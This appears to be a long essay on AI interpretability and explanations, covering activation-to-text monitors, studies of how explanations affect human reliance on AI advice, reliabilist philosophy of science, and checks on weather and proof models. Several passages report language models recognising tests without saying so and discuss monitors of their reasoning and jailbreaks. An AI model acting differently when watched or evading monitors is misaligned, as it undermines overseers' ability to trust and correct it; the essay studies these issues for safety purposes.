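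The verbaliser makes things up in its descriptions. Given a text about Korean historical records, it named a particular chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about details, and claims that recurred from one token to the next were more likely to be true. But the researchers could establish this only for claims about the text, which can be checked by reading it, because they had no such check on claims about what the model was "thinking".

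A language model also writes the descriptions of activations, so they too may be fluent but unfaithful. The verbaliser receives the activation but not the file, so it has less material for inventing a plausible story than a model that explains itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to generate hypotheses and other methods to test them. If the descriptions kept mentioning a claimant's poor English, the agency would know to change that in its next rerun of her file.

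### From full understanding to monitoring

Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced most of these tools, used to concentrate on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the past year it has moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to obtain, while translating activations into text is proving workable.

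Lindsey gives practical reasons for the hurry. Like OpenAI's researchers, the team worries that written reasoning will become harder to monitor, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without it. Investigators of incidents such as the attack during AISI's test also want to know what a model was computing when it acted. Anthropic now runs monitors based on activation-to-text tools in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the same week, gives a similar assessment of the wider field, noting that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

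Google DeepMind's team had made a comparable move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. Its motivating example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to notice when it was being tested. Researchers reduced this tendency by steering the model, which means adding a fixed pattern to its activations, without needing a full account of the model. In a talk on the same change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda argued that simple methods had worked where near-complete understanding had not helped.

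Other researchers still want the full account. Leo Gao of OpenAI defended that aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), published within days of Nanda's post. He argued that understanding a mechanism helps most when rival hypotheses predict the same behaviour, for example when a model might be behaving well only because it expects a test. He also expected this understanding to carry over to future models better than a collection of tricks that happen to work on current ones.

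Gao and his colleagues have tried to make the task easier by training small language models in which most of the weights are zero, so that each unit has few connections. For simple tasks, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a piece of text in a program, they found circuits small enough to describe in full. However, these models need far more computing power than ordinary ones of similar ability, and the work does not yet provide a way to read the large models that people already use.

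Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that if developers could look inside models, they might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions, instead of discovering them one at a time. He also thought that better interpretability could allow models to be used where a few mistakes would be very harmful, such as in high-stakes financial work.

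The pragmatic side has the better record so far. Its methods have traced a fault to bad training data and detected test awareness that never appeared in a model's written output, while nobody has come close to a complete account of a large commercial model. But these successes have all shown that something is present in a model. If the disability agency wanted to assure a court that poor English never lowers a rating, it would need to know that nothing in the model has this effect. A monitor that raises no alarm cannot establish that, so Gao's side is right that the pragmatic methods leave this gap.

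## What explanations do for the people who receive them

A caseworker at a disability agency has to decide whether to accept an AI system's recommended queue and draft letter without seeing the model's activations. In many experiments, researchers have compared people who get only an AI system's advice with people who also get an explanation. Participants usually like the explanations but do not reliably make better decisions with them.

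### Four separate effects

An explanation can make people feel informed. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot and rated, from 1 to 7, how well each reply justified its answer. Adding an explanation raised the average rating from 2.58 to 5.52 when the answer was right and from 2.81 to 5.51 when it was wrong.

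People are poor judges of whether they understand an AI system's output, in the sense of knowing what it depended on. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), participants saw answers from DeepSeek-R1 with different kinds of explanation. They said that R1's reasoning text helped them understand how it had reached its answer in 56.5 percent of cases. They said the same in 83 percent of cases for arguments that a different model had written afterwards to support the answer. R1's text may not accurately reflect how it reached its answer, but the other model's text was written only to support an answer that model had been given.

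Third, explanations may let people predict what the system will do with a new or altered case. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 1,000 people and simple models. Participants made more mistakes when the model's calculation took more steps. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent.

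The effect that matters most to a claimant is appropriate reliance, meaning the caseworker follows the system's advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, use "over-reliance" for accepting wrong advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice.

### More trust, worse decisions

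Suppose the agency's model recommends granting or refusing 100 claims and is right about 80 of them. Caseworkers first see the recommendations alone, and later see them with fluent explanations. The numbers are invented:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 56 | 64 |
| Right advice rejected | 24 | 16 |
| Wrong advice followed | 6 | 16 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 14 | 4 |
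| All advice followed | 62 | 80 |
| Correct decisions | 70 | 68 |

The caseworkers now follow 80 of the model's recommendations instead of 62, so a survey would probably find that they trust it more. But they make two more mistakes overall, because they accept eight more recommendations that are right and ten more that are wrong.

Whether such a change helps depends on how accurate the model is. If $p$ is the share of advice that is right, explanations change the share of correct decisions by

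$$p\,g-(1-p)\,h$$

where $g$ is the increase in how often people follow right advice and $h$ is the increase in how often they follow wrong advice. In the table, $g$ is 0.1 and $h$ is 0.5, so accuracy falls by 2 percentage points. If the model were right 95 percent of the time, the same behaviour would raise accuracy by 7 points, to 77 percent. The caseworkers would be no better at spotting errors, and the agency would get more decisions right by following the model every time.

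Something similar may account for many early successes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed studies in which people made better decisions with an AI that provided explanations, and found that the AI alone would have done better still. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51.1 percent accuracy unaided and 74.6 percent with the AI, which scored 87 percent by itself.

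Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was highlighted words or phrases chosen by LIME or an expert, and for the logic questions, it was a short argument written by an expert.

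People who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence judged the beer reviews correctly 89 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the AI alone and 82 percent for people alone. When they also saw LIME's highlights for the recommended answer, they scored 88 percent, not a significant difference. Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, highlights helped people reject the AI's mistakes, perhaps because most of those mistakes were obvious to a human reader.

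Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the reasons for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not improve. Someone who doubts the AI's advice still has to work out the right answer.

### When people can see the model

Highlights from LIME only approximate what a model does, so an inherently interpretable model might help people more. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), using four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. The model was a weighted sum of two or eight facts about a flat. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the predicted price. Every version predicted the same prices for the ordinary flats, so any difference in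 behaviour on those flats came from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the two-fact model with its weights were the best at predicting its output. But they followed its advice no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box. On ordinary flats, people would on average have been more accurate if they had simply accepted the model's price.

The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same flat with one bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's weights corrected this inflated price less than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted them from the odd layout.

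In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw a model, and the visible weights then did no harm. In the fourth, the visible weights did harm again, but this effect essentially disappeared among people warned that the flat had an unusual combination of rooms. The warning directed their attention to the flat without giving them any information about the model.

### When checking is easy

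Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh, often unconsciously, the effort of checking advice against the benefit of catching a mistake. If so, an explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking sufficiently easier. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits was the correct way out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong one time in five. Some people also saw a line marking the route to that exit, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

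The line made no clear difference on mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. On mazes of 50 by 50, which take a lot of work to solve unaided, people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong exits. Written directions ("left, up, right") took more effort to follow and worked no better than no explanation. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, although only 15 people saw that version. Paying people 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer also reduced over-reliance.

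These explanations helped even though the AI was simulated and there was no computation for them to be faithful to. The line was a justification that people could check against the maze, since a route that crosses no walls proves that the exit is right. Few decisions are so easy to verify. A letter to a claimant, for example, could not prove in this way that her pain does not prevent regular work.

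### Sources, contradictions and length

A language model's explanation is usually harder to check than a line through a maze, because it consists of more claims that may also be false. Kim and colleagues compared explanations with links to sources. Each participant answered eight questions, and the chatbot was right about half of them.

| What came with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
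|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, which is probably why participants often accepted wrong answers even without explanations or sources. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones.

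Whether a chatbot should give an explanation along with its sources depends partly on how often it is right. On these figures, people make more correct decisions with both if the chatbot is right more than about 57 percent of the time, and with sources alone if it is right less often. But an agency may care more about catching wrongful refusals than about its average accuracy, and people caught the most errors when they had sources alone.

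The sources helped, although participants opened one in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who did not. Some of this gap may be because careful people are more likely to open sources. The links were also real and mostly accurate, whereas an invented citation might only make a wrong answer look more credible.

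Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People followed wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 percent of the time when it was consistent. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference. Even so, a developer who trains a model to write smoother explanations without making its answers more accurate risks hiding contradictions that could warn people of a wrong answer.

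An explanation's length can also mislead readers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) asked 301 people to judge how likely it was that answers from older models, such as GPT-3.5, were correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. People's judgments were more accurate when the explanation's wording matched the model's confidence, which was calculated from the probabilities the model gave to possible answers. An agency could use this method only if its model's confidence were a good guide to whether the model's ratings were right.

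Palod and colleagues tested explanations that argue both for and against an answer. They gave five groups of 25 people eight difficult exam problems each, and half of the problems came with wrong answers.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
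| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures are less clear. The summary also did better than no explanation on both right and wrong answers, and the two-sided version's advantage on wrong answers was about seven judgments in 100, which could easily be chance. The idea is still promising, and *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) likewise suggests that explanations offering evidence without recommending a decision may reduce over-reliance.

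Most of this evidence comes from people with little at stake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which 20 used lay people or online workers and many used simulated AI. A caseworker knows the benefit rules and answers for her decisions, so she may check more carefully. But she may also have 40 more files to read that day, which would leave her less time for each check than a volunteer with eight questions has.

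### Explanations in use

The experiments measured how explanations affect people's decisions, while *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* makes practical use part of the definition of explainability. It argues that a system is explainable if it gives people stable ways to check, coordinate and repair what is happening, and that showing them the model's internals seldom does this. One of its examples is an imaginary clinic where patients with chest pain need to see a heart specialist the same day if they score at least two points. A patient gets one point for an abnormal heart trace, one for a raised level of troponin (a blood marker of heart damage) and half a point for being over 65, and loses a point if there is clearly another cause.

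A 70-year-old with an abnormal trace has 1.5 points while the troponin result is pending. When it comes back raised, the nurse changes that one entry and the score becomes 2.5, so everyone can see what caused the increase. The clinic later adds a chatbot, and a doctor asks it what would happen if only the troponin result changed. Its reply, that this depends on the overall picture, is fluent but gives the doctor nothing definite to check.

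In a second example, a screen in a waiting room shows ticket numbers out of order. An AI assistant displays reasons, such as "higher risk", but the patients keep arguing. A clerk then announces that there has been a bus accident, that the next two calls will be emergencies, and that the normal order will resume with ticket 10. The patients sit down again. The clerk has not explained how the software ranks them, but they now know what to expect and can tell if it does not happen.

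The trouble with this theory is that people can repair only the problems they notice. If the software also ranked patients lower for speaking poor English, the clerk's announcement would restore order just as well, and patients in the waiting room couldn't see the bias. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could design flats that the model would misprice because they knew from its weights how much it added per bathroom. Seeing those same weights distracted participants from the error.

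Ordinary use can also give people a false idea of how a system reaches its answers, and nothing in a normal conversation would correct it. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Many took the details it gave in support of an answer as a fairly faithful account of how it had reached that answer, especially when it set them out step by step or cited sources.

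*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* accepts that studying a model's internals can help with auditing and debugging, and limits its main claim to open-ended chatbots in everyday use. Within that scope, its account of what a doctor or claimant needs is convincing. An inspector looking for hidden bias needs something else, such as interpreting the model or rerunning it on many cases.

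### A letter that is cheap to check

The explanations that helped most in these experiments made mistakes quicker to find, as the blue line did. For the caseworker, an explanation helps if it lets her find a mistake faster than she could by reading the whole file. If a draft letter relies on a hospital visit in March, a link to the right page lets her confirm the visit in seconds. But no single page can confirm that someone had no treatment for two years, so she might have to search all 300 pages. A dated list of every treatment record would shorten the search, but only if it came from something other than the model's own summary, since the model could leave the same record out of both.

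A claimant can often check a reported gap in her medical records faster than the caseworker can. She knows whether she saw a doctor last spring, so a letter that names the missing period lets her spot an error at once. The agency could send her the list of dates before it decides, while a correction is still easy to make.

The agency could also flag files with unusual features, and ask caseworkers to record their own view before they see the model's. The flat-price experiments give both ideas some support, but there is little evidence for either from benefits offices. Recording a view first takes time, which an agency that bought the model to clear a backlog may be reluctant to spend.

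Some judgments are hard to check whatever the format of the explanation. When two doctors disagree about whether a claimant's pain prevents regular work, the letter can link to both reports, but the caseworker still has to read and weigh them. A fluent paragraph that seems to spare her the reading would probably make her more confident in the model's rating but no better at telling whether it was right.

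## Reliability and understanding in scientific work

A forecaster choosing between two storm tracks is better placed than the caseworker, because within a week the storm itself will show which model was closer. After enough storms she has a record for each model, and she can use it without knowing how either one works. Some philosophers of science and medicine think such a record can replace both explanation and interpretation. Their argument runs as follows:

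1. People want an explanation of a system's output because they want to know whether to trust it.
2. Testing can show them whether to trust it.
3. So a system that has passed good tests needs no explanation, and nobody needs to interpret it.

### Testing in place of explanation

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan argues that people value interpretability as a means to other goals, such as fair or trustworthy systems, and should pursue those goals by whatever method works. She also doubts that describing how a network works would give the reasons for its output, just as describing how a person's neurons fired would not give that person's reasons for an answer.

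Medicine offers the best evidence that testing can stand in for explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. But a convincing theory can lead them to do harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. A good trial is therefore better evidence than a plausible mechanism, and the same could be true for software.

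*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* responds to authors who think that putting interpretability before accuracy may be a "lethal prejudice". It argues that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, which gives designers a reason to build them. This preference matters if doctors ignore warnings they cannot understand, because even an accurate warning helps a patient only if somebody acts on it. But in the experiments on explanations, people often liked explanations that did not improve their decisions, so doctors' preferences are weak evidence of what helps their patients.

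Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, turn the medical argument into a general theory, computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in believing a system's result if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Two such programs might both have got the last 50 doses right, one through a sound procedure and the other by luck, but only the sound one is likely to get the next 50 right. To tell them apart, Durán and Jongsma rely on four kinds of evidence:

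- comparison of the program's results with known solutions and experimental data
- checks that a result does not depend on some quirk of the model
- the history of similar methods, including their failures
- the judgment of experts

None of these requires anyone to follow the computation. Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency cannot justify trust by itself. If a second program draws a heat map of what the first one supposedly used, a doctor needs a reason to believe the heat map, and using a third program to check it would raise the same problem. The tests with scrambled networks showed that this worry is justified for some saliency maps. But the regress stops once someone can test the explanation directly, as Lindsey and colleagues did by changing features in the original model. A points table avoids the regress because it needs no second program to explain it.

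Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, pointed out that Durán and Jongsma claim reliabilism does not need transparency, yet elsewhere in the same article call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that an algorithm is reliable. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, repeated that their theory is a genuine alternative to transparency, but did not withdraw the other statement. They added that the list of evidence is open and could include a system's estimates of its own uncertainty.

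### Where a good record runs out

Tests show how a system performs under the conditions of the test, but those conditions can change. Véliz and colleagues imagine a program that correctly learns to predict severe cancer in patients from one postcode, where a factory pollutes the area. The factory closes, but five years later the program still overestimates the danger there, and surgeons remove tumours that would never have caused harm. The mistake is hard to notice because a patient who didn't need the operation looks much like one it saved. Véliz and colleagues add that aspirin works the same way from year to year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data.

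Durán accepts that reliability can be local. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments. It succeeded in the American market, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best diagnosis. A reliabilist can answer that users should claim reliability only for the conditions they have tested, and should keep testing. This is good advice for a daily weather forecast but doesn't help with projections of the climate in 2080, which nobody can yet check against actual weather. Acquaviva and colleagues warn that it is difficult to predict how models trained on historical data will perform in the conditions climate change brings.

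Rare events cause trouble even in a stable climate. If a model fails on a share $f$ of the most violent storms, the chance that it gets $n$ of them right in a row is

$$(1-f)^n$$

A model that fails on 14 percent of storms, or about one in seven, still has about a 5 percent chance of succeeding on 20 in a row. A perfect record on 20 storms therefore rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 14 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the model fails on fewer than 1 percent would take about 300 successes in a row, and there may not be 300 comparable storms on record.

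In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained a neural weather model on data without any storms of category 3 or above. The model could not accurately forecast category 5 storms, the strongest class. When they removed the strong storms from the training data for only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. A reliabilist could fairly point out that this test revealed the weakness without anyone looking inside the model.

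The data used to test a model can also be wrong. McGovern, Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues (2021) show in *The Need for Ethical, Responsible, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Environmental Sciences* that reports of hail and tornadoes cluster along roads and in cities, where more people are around to see them. Suppose ten tornadoes strike a city and ten strike open country, and people report nine in the city and four in the country. A model that predicts exactly the reported tornadoes scores perfectly against the reports, though it misses six in the country. Hanson, Stall and colleagues (2023), in *Garbage in, garbage out*, expect such a model to lead to unsuitable emergency responses.

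Durán's own example is a network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate people convicted of or wanted for crimes from everyone else. Its AUC was 0.954. Durán treats this as 95 percent accuracy, but AUC measures ranking, not the share of correct answers. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, so the original network had found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán still denies that anyone is justified in calling a person a criminal based on the network's output, because what counts as crime depends on laws and social conditions that a face does not show.

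Durán concludes that accuracy is only part of reliability, and that researchers must also consider how well a model fits established scientific knowledge and whether it has survived debate and replication. In *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, Scorzato similarly finds standard error analysis insufficient for deep networks because they differ too much from ordinary scientific models. Durán's amendment means reliabilists need not endorse the face classifier, but it also brings back part of the demand for explanation. Experts could reject that classifier because the question it addressed was a bad one, but when a network answers a sensible question, they often cannot judge whether it fits established science until they know something about the information it uses.

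McGovern and colleagues added random noise to a tornado model's radar images and expected the predicted probability of tornadoes to fall, but it stayed high even when an image was mostly noise. They describe this as a discovery made by examining the model, but they examined it by changing its input, which Durán and Jongsma could count as a check for quirks. Such tests can provide some of what people want from explanation if the testers know enough about storms to choose revealing inputs.

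Relying on tests also means assuming that a system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. This is of little concern for a weather model, which receives the same kind of data either way. It matters more for a language model that analyses data or operates laboratory software, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that a model recognised tests without mentioning it. More realistic tests help, as does checking samples of the model's everyday work. Reliabilists could also accept monitors that read activations, since their list of evidence is open. They would then be treating interpretation as one source of evidence among several, which is reasonable but does not make it dispensable.

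People also want explanations for purposes other than trust. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. To keep the baby safe, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. The algorithm can be entirely reliable about the risk without settling what to do. Véliz and colleagues add that a program recommending chemotherapy might contain a judgment about how much pain a longer life is worth, which the patient cannot question if nobody can find it. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (2020) distinguishes the moral justification for a decision from the justification for believing an output. Similarly, a claimant with a legal right to reasons for a refusal keeps that right even when the system that refused her is accurate.

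Durán and Jongsma agree that a trustworthy result does not by itself justify acting on it. They recommend that medical systems rank several suitable treatments, with their risks, so that patients can choose according to their own values. This remedy is sensible, and it requires explaining the options rather than the algorithm.

### Trusting a result and understanding the world

Another reason scientists want more than accuracy is that they want to understand what they study. An atmospheric researcher may be certain that a model predicts storms well and still want to know why storms move as they do.

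In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) argues that opacity matters less in scientific work than philosophers tend to suppose. He distinguishes the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which they show that it is right. A chemist may get an idea from a dream if she then supports it by experiment. Similarly, an opaque network can suggest where to look, and its opacity does not weaken a finding that scientists establish by other means.

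One of his cases concerns aftershocks, the smaller earthquakes that follow a large one. The best available theory predicted their locations with an AUC of 0.583, barely better than chance. A neural network trained on past earthquakes reached 0.85. Researchers compared the network's maps of probable aftershocks with maps of known physical quantities. Three quantities describing stress in the rock, which geophysicists had not considered relevant, accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. Nobody had to establish whether the network represented those quantities internally, because the improved theory had to be justified by physical principles and its own predictions.

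The aftershock case supports the use of deep learning less strongly than it appears to. In *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*, Mignan and Broccardo (2019) matched the network's AUC with a logistic regression that had two free parameters, compared with more than 13,000 in the network. Duede's logical point still holds, since a discovery can be valid even if the tool used to make it was poorly chosen. But a geophysicist who had tried the logistic regression first would have had a model she could interpret.

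Duede thinks opacity becomes a problem when scientists treat a network's output as the finding itself, such as a predicted protein shape. He wrote that nobody had yet established a theory of reliability that would justify such outputs without reference to the network's logic. Durán and Jongsma would say that they had done so a year earlier. A laboratory can check a single prediction by measuring the protein's shape, so the disagreement is about the many predicted shapes that nobody will ever measure.

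Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the obstacle to understanding is instead a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it represents. Her example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which anyone can run with two kinds of coin on a chessboard. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30 percent of its neighbours are of its own kind. The player repeats this until no coin moves, and the board ends up segregated. Schelling showed how mild individual preferences could segregate a city without any racist institutions, but without evidence about why real people move house, he could not show that they had done so anywhere.

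Sullivan uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it represents. Schelling's model is fully transparent, yet researchers could not use it to explain any actual city until they tested it against data years later. She infers that scientists can also gain understanding from an opaque neural network if enough evidence connects it to the world.

The example proves that transparency is not sufficient for understanding, but not that scientists can do without transparency. Räz and Beisbart (2022), in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, argue against Sullivan that our poor understanding of deep networks limits what we can understand with them. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, objects to the comparison with Schelling because a network trained on observations already has an empirical link to its subject. According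 to Jensen, scientists are instead uncertain about the mechanism, meaning the causes that connect the inputs to the outcome.

Jensen's description fits the aftershock network better. The network's accuracy on real earthquakes was good evidence of a link, but the researchers had no explanation until they found the stress quantities. Sullivan could partly reply with a point from her later work, where she writes that what matters is the high-level features a model relies on, rather than the inner details of how it works. But someone has to find out what those features are, by experimenting on the inputs or interpreting the model. If she grants this, the remaining disagreement is mostly about how much scientists need to know about a network, and nobody in the debate requires an account of every parameter.

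### Giving a weather model impossible weather

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run a neural weather model operationally since February 2025, alongside its physics-based model. Neural models score well on ordinary days, but those scores do not show whether a model has learned how air behaves or only which weather patterns tend to follow others.

Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam (2024) investigated this in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*. They took Pangu-Weather, a neural model from the Chinese company Huawei, and started it from long-term average conditions, which are much smoother than the weather on any real day. They then disturbed those conditions in four ways for which meteorologists already knew roughly what should happen:

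| Disturbance | What the model produced |
|---|---|
| Steady heating over part of the tropics | The pattern of winds that classical theory predicts near the heating, and waves spreading towards the poles |
| A small disturbance on the winter jet stream over the North Pacific | A realistic storm with weather fronts |
| A change in the pressure pattern alone, with the air at rest | Winds that came into balance with the pressure in about six hours |
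| A weak low-pressure area in the subtropical Atlantic | A hurricane, if the low was deeper than about 5 hectopascals, but none in air without moisture |

Hakim and Masanam concluded that the model had encoded realistic physics and that researchers could use it to try out ideas before running computationally intensive physical models. They ran the kind of physically informed experiment that Acquaviva and colleagues recommend. This was not interpretation, because they did not examine the model's parameters, but it is much better evidence about unfamiliar conditions than another year of ordinary forecasts would be.

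That evidence still covers only four situations. Selz and Craig (2023) gave the same model, Pangu-Weather, a different physical test in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* In the real atmosphere, very small disturbances grow quickly, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. In Pangu-Weather they grew much too slowly. A researcher who used the model to estimate that limit would get a badly wrong answer, even though the model makes good forecasts for next week.

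The forecaster with the two tracks can use the same method. Suppose the neural model's eastern track depends on a trough of low pressure approaching the storm. She, or more likely a colleague with time to spare, can rerun the model with a weaker trough. If the track shifts west, she has learned that tonight's forecast depends on the trough's strength, which a weather balloon or an aircraft can measure. Hanson and colleagues consider clear explanations crucial when people decide whether to alert the public, and this one would be useful. If there is no time for this test, the model's record on similar storms is a sound basis for a warning, unless the storm is far stronger than any in the record.

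### Proofs nobody needs to trust

Mathematics is the clearest case in which checking an AI system's output can replace explaining the system. Proofs written in the computer language Lean are detailed enough for a small program to confirm that every step follows from the rules. The check doesn't depend on how the proof was found, so an opaque AI system can produce a proof that is as certain as any in mathematics. People still have to make sure that the statement in Lean means what they think it means, but they can do this by reading the statement, without studying the system that proved it.

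In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, wrote that the result came with a proof checked in Lean and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The Lean check had already left little doubt about the result, so the simpler proofs are valuable because people can more easily follow them and see why it is true.

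The Jacobian conjecture, which fell a few months earlier, separates certainty from understanding even more sharply. It concerns maps built from polynomials, such as

$$F(x,y)=(x+y^2,\;y)$$

Subtracting $y^2$ from the first coordinate undoes this map. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or squeezes the space around each point, and here it equals 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first. Refuting it requires a polynomial map with a constant nonzero determinant that sends two different points to the same place, since no map can send that place back to both points.

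*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026) discusses a map that shows the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Someone using Anthropic's model Fable had found the map by July 2026. Tao noted that the example is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. Readers can check it with some algebra, without trusting Fable. They then know for certain that the conjecture is false, but may not know why this map succeeds where generations of attempts had failed, or what it implies for the two-dimensional case, which it does not settle. To understand these things, they need an explanation of the counterexample, which mathematicians can look for in the formula itself without interpreting Fable.

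Duede's other case comes from the theory of knots, and in it the network contributed only a suggestion. Mathematicians suspected a connection between a knot's geometry and its signature, a whole number that comes from algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right 78 percent of the time, against 25 percent for guessing. An attribution method based on gradients picked out three measurements as the most important. From these the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the slope, and made a conjecture. They found knots that violated it, revised it, and proved that for some constant $c$, every knot $K$ of a large class called hyperbolic satisfies

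$$|2\sigma(K)-\text{slope}(K)|\le c\,\text{vol}(K)\,\text{inj}(K)^{-3}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the signature, and vol and inj are two other geometric measurements. If the attribution had been unfaithful, the mathematicians might have wasted months on the wrong measurements, but they could not have arrived at a false theorem. Duede adds that they could have found the three measurements without attribution, by training networks on different combinations of measurements. The explanation in a benefits letter therefore has to be more faithful than a hint to a mathematician.

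### A hypothesis from inside a protein model

In biology, the inside of a model can be its most interesting part. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings by predicting hidden letters. To do this well, it has to pick up regularities in how proteins are built, some of which biologists may not know.

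In *InterPLM*, Elana Simon and James Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ESM-2, a protein model from Meta, and compared the resulting features with a database of known protein parts. In a single layer, they found up to 2,548 features that matched known biological concepts, such as the sites where a protein binds to other molecules. The layer's ordinary units had at most 46 clear matches.

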